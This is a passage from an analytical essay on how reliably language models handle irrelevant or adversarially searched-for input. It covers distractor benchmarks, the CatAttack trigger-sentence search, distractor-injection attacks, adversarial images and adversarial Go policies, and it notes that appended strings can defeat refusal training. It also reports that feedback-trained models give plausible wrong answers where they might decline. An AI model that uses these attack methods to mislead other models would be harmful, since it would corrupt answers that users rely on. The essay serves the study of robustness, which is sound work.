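| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The largest drop reported in the abstract is 65 per cent, which is apparently Phi-3-mini's loss from its score on the original GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues take the results as a sign that models match patterns from their training text instead of reasoning. In that text, a remark that some of the fruit is different usually leads to a subtraction.

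Every prompt began with eight solved problems. The team replaced these with eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant statement. Some models did no better, although a few weaker ones improved a lot. The team also tried eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant statement, which should have made it obvious that the models could ignore such statements. Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

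Some of the added statements are less clearly irrelevant than the one about the kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" makes the donation sound like a condition of the question, so a careful person might do the same. Another problem asks what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. o1-preview calculated last year's bill instead, which is wrong on any sensible reading. The paper gives no human scores on these problems, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from questions that would also mislead people.

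ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that many evaluations lack the statistics to support their conclusions, and uses Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper as its example. It disputes the smaller differences that appeared when only names and numbers changed, which Mirzadeh and colleagues concede are not significant under the critics' assumptions. The GSM-NoOp losses are a separate result and are much too large for chance to explain. Even if we treat the test as only 100 independent questions, GPT-4o's loss is about six times its standard error.

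*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, an article on whether the 2026 models still fail, notes that people still commonly cite the original paper. But its scores are a poor guide to present models. In the table, o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model, lost about half as many points as GPT-4o. If that trend has continued, the average loss from irrelevant statements should now be smaller.

### Random letters before a question

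Results on individual questions can change substantially even when the average loss is small. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for these changes in eight recent models. They used pseudo-words such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa" rather than a plausible statement. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, excluding any that were too common in English, and joined randomly chosen strings into texts of 10,000 tokens, or about 21,000 characters. Such a text contains no facts or anything a reader could reasonably take as a hint about the answer.

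Zhang and colleagues placed each text in a separate message before the question. They used 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 500 questions from each of three other benchmarks, which were MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions; and SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the final answer in each reply was correct, so the rigid marking that inflated some results on prompt layout is unlikely to explain these results.

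Each model answered every question 20 times without added text. It then answered 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. These repetitions give a success rate for each question under both conditions. If Δᵢ is the success rate on question i with the added text minus the rate without it, then over N questions

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N.

Worst-tail degradation uses only the m questions with the lowest values of Δᵢ, where m is a tenth of N:

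worst-tail degradation = −(sum of those m values) / m.

Suppose added text lowers a model's success rate on one question from 90 to 40 per cent, raises it on another from 40 to 90, and leaves eight others unchanged. The average change is zero, but instability is 10 points, because two changes of 50 points are spread over ten questions. Worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

The instability measure can miss some changes because it averages over the ten texts before taking the absolute value. If one text helped with a question and another did equal harm, the question would count as stable.

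#### Correcting for rerun noise

Even with 20 answers in each condition, rerun noise alone would make the two success rates differ by about 13 points on average for a question that a model gets right half the time. Worst-tail degradation has a further problem, because picking the questions with the largest drops also picks those where the second set of answers scored low by chance.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this noise from the answers without added text. They drew at random from each question's 20 answers to make simulated "before" and "after" sets, then calculated both measures as if text had been added. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average, called the noise floor, from the real results. On MMLU-Pro, for example, subtracting a noise floor of 10.6 points reduced GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation from 20.6 points to 10.0.

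The correction may sometimes remove too much. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the corrected instability is 1.2 points and the average change is −2.1, but instability can't be smaller than the size of the average change. The team also used half of the answers to identify the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, so that bad luck in one half did not carry over to the other. This method usually gave slightly higher figures than the subtraction, such as a loss of 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro.

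#### Results by model

The table gives the results for two of the benchmarks in percentage points, after the noise correction for instability and the worst tenth.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth | GPQA: average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
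| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Adding irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by less than one point on each of the four benchmarks. On the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions, however, its success rate fell by about 10 points, a drop that gains on other questions offset in the average.

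Mistral Large 3 lost only 3.0 points on GPQA as a whole but 53.2 on its worst tenth of questions. That tenth has only 19 questions, so the figure is imprecise. The second method estimated the loss at 61.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 40.0 to 74.8. Even a 40-point loss would mean that irrelevant text took Mistral from usually right to usually wrong on some questions, or close to it.

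These are large losses from an irrelevant change, as the third premise requires, but they affect a minority of questions. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that deteriorated most accounted for 88.3 per cent of all the change. The models also differ a lot. GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large 3 have similar scores on MMLU-Pro without added text (80.2 and 74.9 per cent), yet Mistral's worst-tail degradation is nearly five times as large. Neither model's result is therefore enough to show that general models all have this failing or that they all lack it.

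The averages aren't always stable either. With the random letters added, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 8.5 points higher on GPQA and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 5.9 points lower on SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 looks stable on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest benchmark, but it got only 3.8 per cent right to begin with, so its score had little room to fall.

#### What goes wrong, and what goes right

One MMLU-Pro question asks for 22 / 2 + 9. In a reply to the question without added text, GPT-5.4 first gave 19, then calculated 20 and corrected itself. In a reply to the question with the random letters, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept that answer.

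Another question asks for the lowest price at which a manufacturer can sell a saw without a short-term loss, if the direct costs are $13 and the overheads $10. The benchmark's answer is $13, because overheads don't change in the short term. GPT-5.4 answered $23 without added text and $13 when random letters were added. The letters contain no information about economics, so the model must already have been able to reach both answers, and the added text affected which one it gave.

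Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify such cases where GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62 per cent of the new errors were calculation mistakes, and on SimpleQA, 96 per cent were false facts. Badly written questions don't seem to be the cause, because three models rated each question for ambiguity and their ratings were unrelated to how much GPT-5.4's success rate changed.

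The affected questions also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Two models' lists of the 50 questions on which they deteriorated most typically share about eight questions, when chance alone would give five. Noisy measurements alone don't explain this, because when the team split a single model's answers into two halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average. Each model has its own weak questions, so testing one model gives almost no information about which questions another will fail on.

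#### How much text it takes

Ten thousand tokens of random letters fill several pages and might well distract a person who had to read them before an exam question, so it is debatable whether adding them is a small departure from ordinary conditions. But Zhang and colleagues also tried texts of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, and even the shortest produced some instability and worst-tail degradation. Ten tokens are about three pseudo-words, which is less than people sometimes paste in by mistake.

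Longer texts generally did more harm. GPT-5.4's loss on its worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100 tokens. The trend for GPT-5.4 could be interpreted as graceful degradation if text length is treated as the distance from ordinary conditions.

The results for individual questions don't fit that pattern well. If performance on each question declined steadily as the text grew, the questions harmed by ten tokens should also be harmed by 10,000. The changes in performance at the two lengths had a correlation of only 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.5. Nor is there a length of added text beyond which a model consistently fails a given question, like the distance beyond which a digital radio loses its signal.

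Other kinds of irrelevant text have this effect too. The team tested GPT-5.4 with random tokens, ordinary web pages and a conversation in which it had already answered 20 other questions. All three caused instability, and the conversation caused the most. The questions affected by one kind of text partly overlapped with those affected by another, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. The team did not select these texts for causing errors, whereas some researchers use automated search to find distractions that do.

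#### The effect of reasoning

Every model in the table had reasoning turned off, except the bottom two, which had it set to the lowest level. The prompt asked for an answer with a brief explanation. In the arithmetic example, GPT-5.4 gave its answer before doing the sum, which is an unreliable way to do arithmetic whether or not the question contains random letters.

At the low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 produced only about 130 tokens of reasoning per question, but this raised its MMLU-Pro score without added text from 81.2 to 87.9 per cent and sharply reduced both its instability and its worst-tail degradation. Most of the gap between it and GPT-5.5 disappeared. Going from medium to high effort did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for either model.

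GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, but it can think step by step when prompted. The table shows its loss, in percentage points, on the worst tenth of questions.

| Benchmark | Brief explanation | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 11.8 | 7.6 |

The improvement is largest on questions that require reasoning and smaller on SimpleQA, which tests whether a model can recall a fact. The errors that remained in GPT-5.4 at high effort fit this pattern. Calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but the model still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one in the prompt.

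The main results therefore overstate the problem for people who use a model with reasoning turned on. They are more relevant to products that turn it off to save time or money. Neither reasoning nor step-by-step prompts fully removed the problem.

### Irrelevant personal details

Real messages often contain facts about the sender and seldom contain random letters. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user reveals such facts before asking a benchmark question. The user might mention their first language, one of 18, or whether they have health insurance. The simulation also varied how educated the user sounded and whether their tone was assertive or apologetic. The last message was always the original question, word for word.

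They tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families on 100 questions from HealthBench, which covers medical advice, and 100 from StrongReject, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. They mainly measured the share of originally correct answers that became wrong after the simulated conversation. This share reached more than 17 per cent on HealthBench and ranged from 2.5 to 12.5 per cent on StrongReject.

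These rates are hard to interpret because Kondrup and colleagues report no correction for rerun noise, and averaging over five runs doesn't remove it. A model with an 83 per cent chance of getting each question right would, on average, lose 17 per cent of its right answers when rerun on the same prompts. The rates also leave out wrong answers that became right. The team also counted changes in both directions and got a higher figure, but noise would produce a higher figure too.

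Kondrup and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the personal details or the longer conversation caused the changes. A comparison with an equally long conversation that revealed nothing about the user would help separate the two. The random letters and earlier questions in *The Illusion of Robustness* had large effects without any personal details, so the length of the conversation is a serious alternative explanation.

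Personal details can also be relevant to medical advice. A good doctor might use simpler words with a patient who struggles with English, or suggest a cheaper clinic to someone without insurance. HealthBench grades answers against fixed criteria, so a model could lose marks for adapting its answer to the user. A model used to check the edited questions classified all those from HealthBench as still posing the same task, but this doesn't show that the best answer was the same for every patient.

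The same team also tried preceding the question with a remark on its topic that contained no personal details. Before a problem about making change with coins, for example, they added a general fact about when a common method for such problems fails. On HealthBench, these remarks turned 27.2 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones, more than any other kind of distraction they tried. They also report high rates on GSM8K, which suggests that newer models can still be distracted in school arithmetic. But these figures have the same problem with noise, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size.

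### Agents that read long files

A person asking a chatbot a short question can leave out irrelevant text, but an agent usually can't. To change one line of a program, it may have to read long source files, error logs and the output of other tools, most of it unrelated to that line. An agent that searches the web collects the same kind of pages that made GPT-5.4 unstable. An agent's earlier steps also stay in its prompt, much like the conversation about other questions, which had the largest effect.

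Agents also act on their answers, so a mistake can do more harm than it would in a chat. An agent that misreads which of two folders is the backup may delete the wrong one, and every later step then builds on that mistake.

A simple calculation illustrates how small risks add up. Suppose that irrelevant text causes an error in 1 per cent of an agent's steps, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never notices or repairs the error. The chance that a task of 50 steps contains at least one such error is

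1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

About 39 per cent of the tasks would contain one. The 1 per cent is assumed for illustration. Zhang and colleagues tested single questions and did not measure how instability accumulates over many steps, which they leave to future work.

Real agents could do better or worse than this. Many can catch some of their errors by checking their work, for example by running a program's tests. The steps are also probably not independent, because the same irrelevant text stays in the prompt from one step to the next. If that makes errors cluster, fewer tasks will contain any errors, but those that do will tend to contain several.

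The calculation also includes only the harm from irrelevant text. In most of the models, adding irrelevant text to single questions changed about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and it might also help an agent succeed at some tasks it would otherwise have failed. The overall failure rate could then stay about the same, but different tasks would fail. That would still matter to someone who had tested an agent successfully on a task and then let it do the same task in a folder with a few more files.

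## Inputs searched for because they cause failure

Zhang and colleagues picked their random letters without checking how they affected the answers. Someone trying to make a model fail can instead try many edits and keep the ones that work. Average-case robustness is how well performance holds up under typical or random changes, while worst-case robustness is how well it holds up under changes searched for because they cause failure. A system can have high average-case robustness and almost no worst-case robustness.

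### Adversarial images

Much of the research on finding inputs that cause failure goes back to image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network recognised correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would make the network mislabel each one. They found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. The altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye, but AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole set of them "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues called these inputs adversarial examples.

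They also compared these changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The table shows how often two small networks misread the digits. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the second column gives the typical change per pixel.

| Type of change | Size | Errors, smaller network (%) | Errors, larger network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
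| Random noise | 0.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Searched for | about 0.06 | 100 | 100 |

The error rate was 100 per cent because the search went on until every digit failed. The important finding is that very small changes were enough. In another test, random noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51 per cent. Szegedy and colleagues describe the failures as "pockets" that random sampling around a picture is unlikely to hit. A researcher who tested these networks only with noise would conclude that they degrade gracefully, which is true for noise but not for changes found by search.

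Some adversarial examples also work on networks other than the one they were made for. Examples made for the larger network caused the smaller one to misclassify 20.3 per cent of digits, and those made for the smaller network caused the larger one to misclassify 6.6 per cent. Larger amounts of random noise caused no errors. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures. An attacker can therefore search for them on one network and use them against another.

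### How small changes add up

Researchers first suspected that these failures occurred because deep networks respond to their input in complicated, highly nonlinear ways. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that the networks respond too much like a simple weighted sum.

Take a unit with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.5 or −0.5. Now change every input by 0.01, up or down. Each change moves the unit's total by 0.005. If the directions are random, most of these movements cancel, and the total typically shifts by

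0.01 × 0.5 × √10,000 = 0.5.

If someone who knows the weights raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, nothing cancels, and the total shifts by

0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50.

No single input has changed more than before, but the effect is a hundred times as large. In general, this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 brightness values, so the ratio is nearly 400.

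To see how this affects a degradation curve, suppose the unit's answer is right whenever its total is above zero, and its undisturbed total is 10.

| Change to each input | Random directions | Directions chosen to lower the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost never wrong | right |
| 0.003 | almost never wrong | wrong |
| 0.1 | wrong 2% of the time | wrong |
| 0.2 | wrong 16% of the time | wrong |
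| 0.5 | wrong 34% of the time | wrong |

The system degrades gracefully under changes in random directions but fails abruptly, like the digital radio, at 0.002 when the directions are chosen. Both columns describe the same sum, so whether the failure is gradual or abrupt depends on who picks the changes. The total moves steadily in both cases, but the yes-or-no answer jumps.

The connectionists' argument for graceful degradation also does not hold here, because a change chosen to cause failure moves every input slightly in the harmful direction, so none are left to outweigh the damage.

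Goodfellow and colleagues tested their explanation with an attack that was quick to compute. For each pixel, they calculated whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error, then changed every pixel by the same amount in that direction. On MNIST, with changes of 0.25, one network misread 89.4 per cent of the digits, though people could still read them easily. Such a crude method should have worked badly if the failures had depended on the network's response being highly nonlinear.

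They then tried to remove the weakness through training. Networks trained on digits with random noise did no better, misreading between 86 and 90 per cent of the adversarial digits, while a network trained on adversarial digits misread 17.9 per cent. Training for average-case robustness therefore gave almost no worst-case robustness, as expected from the arithmetic, because random changes mostly cancel and give the network little to learn from.

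The explanation also makes these failures a poor way to distinguish general models from other systems. A linear classifier is about the simplest program that can learn to tell a 3 from a 7, and the same attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Theorists still study how widespread the weakness is, and a 2026 paper on one common family of image networks gives its finding in its title, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. If graceful degradation required robustness to worst-case inputs, hardly any system that learns from data would degrade gracefully.

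### Sentences that mislead reasoning models

The calculation applies only loosely to text, because a search can't change a word by 0.01. It has to add or replace whole tokens, and a reader can see every edit.

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) attacked an early question-answering model that worked by selecting operations such as "last" and "min". The researchers identified irrelevant words that tended to trigger each operation and combined them into meaningless phrases. Four such phrases together cut the model's accuracy from 33.5 to 3.3 per cent. Equally meaningless phrases, made of words to which the model gave little weight, reduced it only to 27.1 per cent. As in the linear example, the damage depended on whether the change lined up with the model's weak points.

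The best-known recent case is CatAttack, from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which looked for sentences that would make a reasoning model fail at any mathematics problem they were added to. GPT-4o adds text before or after a problem without changing the problem itself. DeepSeek V3 then tries to solve the altered version, and another model checks its answer. If V3 gets it right, GPT-4o uses the earlier attempts to write a different addition, up to 20 times. The target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company, but R1 is slow and expensive to run, so the search used V3 instead.

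V3 solved 1,618 of the team's 2,000 problems in their original form. For 574 of these, or 35 per cent, the search found an altered version that V3 got wrong. R1 then got 114 of those 574 altered versions wrong.

These figures may overstate the effect of the added text, because a search that stops at the first wrong answer also collects ordinary mistakes. If V3 had a 2 per cent chance of a slip on every attempt, 20 attempts would produce at least one on 33 per cent of the problems, even if the added text did nothing. The search also collects problems whose meaning has changed. When Rajeev and colleagues checked R1's failures by hand, only 60 per cent of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1's answer was really wrong in about 80 per cent of those. That leaves roughly 55 of the 114 failures, and R1 might have got some of those problems wrong anyway.

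#### The three sentences

The team took three sentences from the successful attacks, each of which could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20 per cent of earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each sentence to 225 new problems and ran R1 and a smaller model, a version of Qwen trained on R1's output, several times on each. The table shows the error rate as a multiple of the rate without any added sentence.

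| Added sentence | R1 | Qwen 32B trained on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| At least one of the three succeeds | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The sentence about cats, which gave the attack its name, had no effect on R1 by itself. Yet according to the abstract, adding it to any problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The threefold increase in the last row is R1's rise from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. It counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to an error, so each problem had three chances to fail. If 1.5 per cent is R1's error rate on a single attempt, as the description suggests, three attempts at the unedited problem could produce an error up to

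1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4 per cent

of the time. The same calculation for Qwen gives 8.3 per cent, and the reported figure is 8.0. The headline result could therefore come entirely from counting three tries against one.

The separate figures for each sentence don't have this problem, and they suggest a real but modest effect. However, 1.5 per cent of 225 problems is between three and four, so a doubling means about seven, and a few unlucky answers would noticeably change the result.

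Two of the sentences aren't clearly irrelevant either. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and earns back the cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. When the advice on saving was added, V3 answered $4,625. That is correct if Kim saves 20 per cent of her profit and uses only the rest to recover the cost, so V3 apparently treated the advice as part of the problem.

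The question about 175 also suggests an answer. Without it, R1 correctly found that one side of a triangle was 61 long. When the prompt ended with "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", R1 made a mistake in the geometry, ran into contradictions, and settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. A nervous student might do the same if an examiner gave that hint. Rajeev and colleagues say that people ignore the added sentences, but they did not test any people. Of the three added sentences, only the one about cats is plainly trivial, and it did not change R1's error rate.

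The added sentences also made some answers much longer. R1 used 2,346 tokens to solve the triangle problem correctly without the added sentence, and 16,420 tokens to reach a wrong answer with it. Length more than doubled for 16.2 per cent of R1's answers and 9.9 per cent of those from OpenAI's o1. Longer answers cost more money even when they are correct. The paper does not show how often an answer doubles in length when the same prompt is run again. It also gives no error rates for o1, so it does not establish that the sentences make o1 less accurate.

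A later version of the work covers more models. *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a blog post by the software company Weights & Biases, reports that the team added its sentences to 1,000 school arithmetic problems and found that some models became up to 700 per cent more likely to answer wrongly. On easy problems, that could mean an error rate rising from 0.5 to 4 per cent. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them, and models trained on known distractions still failed on new ones. The team was extending its own experiment, so this is not an independent replication.

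#### Larger effects from larger changes

Searches that can change more of the input do more damage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, hid a second, complicated task inside the prompt and reduced reasoning models' accuracy by up to 60 per cent. Training on such attacks improved robustness by more than 50 points. But a competing task isn't a trivial change, because a person who found two tasks in one message might also wonder which to do.

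Automated searches for inputs that cause failure can make a question harder without anyone intending it. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes an example that misled every model tested, but the example contained extra arithmetic conditions as well as distractions, so it was partly just a harder problem. Researchers who reward a search for producing wrong answers have to check that it didn't get them by changing the question.

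Appended strings have also defeated the safety training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests.

### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

A system can become very good at its task and still have pockets of failure. Programs now play Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo.

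The attacker won by steering KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Most famously, it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect until too late. The same approach beat other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and beat the programs unaided.

Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained on the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-built positions that contained the weakness, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

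KataGo has advantages that a language model lacks, because its game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and it can practise against itself without limit. If defences fail there, they are unlikely to be easy for a system that has to handle any text. That is an argument by analogy, though, and KataGo is not a general model. The ring is also not a trivial change, because it is a different position that calls for different moves. KataGo's failure is closer to the flight planner's in Texas, except that a Go opponent has a reason to create the conditions for failure, whereas the weather created them by chance.

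### Whether rare failures matter

One reading is that failures found by search have little to do with ordinary reliability and don't by themselves show that a model is brittle. Hendrycks and colleagues left such inputs out of their tests for roughly this reason. Ordinary users don't run an optimiser over their questions, and the pockets of inputs that Szegedy and colleagues describe are by definition hard to hit by accident.

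How reassuring this is depends on the number of prompts. Suppose that one ordinary prompt in a million causes such a failure. A person who sends twenty prompts a day would wait well over a century, on average, to encounter one. A service that answers a hundred million prompts a day would encounter a hundred daily, and if the prompts were instructions to agents with access to people's files, people would notice the failures. This rate is invented, because a search that finds a failure doesn't measure how common such failures are.

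Average performance over all possible inputs is the wrong figure to rely on when someone has a motive to search for failures, because the inputs no longer arrive at random. A job applicant whose CV goes through an automated screener can try out different wordings, and a seller can do the same with product descriptions that shopping agents read. They don't need access to the system they want to fool, because some attacks that work on one model also work on others. They also need to succeed only once, because they can reuse the successful text and anyone can copy it.

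On the second reading, searched-for failures show what a network has learned. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). In their main experiment, they altered photographs slightly so that a network would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the dog as a cat. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled. But a new network trained only on them still recognised ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about what cats look like, even though people don't see it.

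Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) summarises their view that a network trained only to reduce its errors will use anything that predicts the right label, whether or not it means anything to a person. On this view, an adversarial change replaces the cues the network relies on without changing the ones people rely on.

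If this is right, the failures come from the same cues that make the network accurate, rather than from isolated faults in an otherwise humanlike system. That would explain why the failures transfer between networks that learned from similar data and why they are hard to train away. It would also explain why people can't judge how far an altered image is from ordinary conditions, since they don't see the part that changed. However, the experiment used photographs and does not show that language models rely on comparable cues to answer questions.

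### Whether people have adversarial examples too

People are not entirely immune to these changes, though the second reading assumes they are. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues very briefly showed people pictures altered to fool several image networks at once. The changes made people choose the wrong label more often, even when the right one was available. To check whether the changes simply made the pictures harder to see, the team also applied them upside down, which disturbs a picture just as much. The upside-down changes caused fewer errors, so the particular pattern affected people as well as networks.

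The effect was modest, with accuracy about 10 per cent lower when the pictures were shown for 60 to 70 milliseconds, according to the 2023 paper on human-identifiable features. Such a short glimpse leaves the brain little time to check a first impression, so it works more like an image network that processes each picture in a single pass. Firestone's advice to give people the machine's limitations suggests the same kind of test, and by that standard some of the gap between people and networks is due to the difference in viewing time.

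Small alterations that mislead networks can also influence people who have unlimited time to look. In experiments published by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2023, people saw two slightly altered versions of the same picture and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat, although neither showed one. They were more likely than chance to pick the version that networks classified as a cat, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255. The alterations biased people's choices only slightly, though, whereas a network may confidently change its label.

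In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people images designed to fool a machine and asked them to guess what the machine had called each one. People guessed reliably, which suggests that the machine's mistakes often have some basis that a person can see. But Zhou and Firestone doubt that this would work for the most famous kind of adversarial image, in which a tiny change to every pixel makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. People can also work out what a machine would say without making the same mistake, just as someone can see why a program took a cloud for a sheep and still know that it is a cloud.

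The 2023 paper on human-identifiable features reports that the changes themselves contain recognisable shapes, even when the attacker makes no special effort to put them there. This also weakens the idea that networks and people use entirely separate cues. The two still differ greatly in how strongly the changes affect them, since an alteration that slightly biases a person's guess can take a network from always right to always wrong.

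Even this comparison is somewhat biased against the networks, because the researchers searched for changes that fool machines and then tried them on people. Nobody can run the reverse search, which would require measuring the strength of every connection in a person's brain, or putting thousands of versions of one question to someone who forgets each before seeing the next. Such a search might find something like optical illusions. People's worst-case robustness is therefore largely unknown, and the claim that they would pass a test that every network fails is a guess, though a reasonable one for changes too small to see.

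## Whether users or models can foresee the failures

The fourth premise is that nobody can tell beforehand which inputs will cause a failure. This matters because an abrupt failure does little harm if everyone knows where it will happen. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display fails completely at the ninth digit, but this misleads nobody because its limit, unlike the flight planner's, is obvious. A language model's user might judge the risk of failure from how hard a question looks or from what the model got right before. The model's own confidence might also indicate the risk.

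### Difficulty as a guide

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether models fail on the questions that people find hard. They used 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The most capable was the 2023 version of GPT-4. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical edits such as rescheduling an agenda. They asked each question in 15 natural wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers.

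For most tasks, they measured difficulty by a feature of the question, such as the number of letters in an anagram or carries in a sum. They then converted this measure to a scale from 0 to 100, using a survey of how often people expected an average person to fail.

With few exceptions, the harder people expected a question to be, the less often the models got it right. But the models also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model answered even 60 per cent of the simplest ones correctly, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Errors nearly disappeared only in GPT-4's answers to science questions of low to medium difficulty.

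Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds at "3913 + 92 =". A user who has seen it add 50-digit numbers has no reason to check such a small sum.

Their measure of predictability, called difficulty concordance, is highest for a model that fails as abruptly as a digital radio, getting everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. A model whose accuracy falls gradually as questions get harder degrades more gracefully, but it makes some errors at every level of difficulty. Many users would reasonably prefer abrupt failure if they knew the difficulty at which it began.

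A model can also warn users by declining to answer. Zhou and colleagues counted these replies, and replies that made no sense, separately from wrong answers. Early models often gave one or the other, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong. Models with more training on human feedback usually gave a plausible answer instead, and GPT-4 almost always did. Models also didn't reliably decline more often as questions got harder.

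People did not make up for the missing warnings. Participants in a second survey, who judged whether the models' answers were correct, often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard. Both the models' errors and the participants' oversights were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing the letters. Most participants were not experts, so a chemist would probably have caught more of the errors in chemistry.

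A question's difficulty did not reliably predict how sensitive models were to its wording. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more stable than those without such training, but they were still sometimes unstable at every level of difficulty. Some wordings improved answers to hard questions but worsened answers to easy ones, so someone who adopts a wording because it solved a hard problem may start getting wrong answers to easy ones.

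These models are old, and the study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning. In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples, which they call anecdotal, can show that the failures still occurred, but not how common they were.

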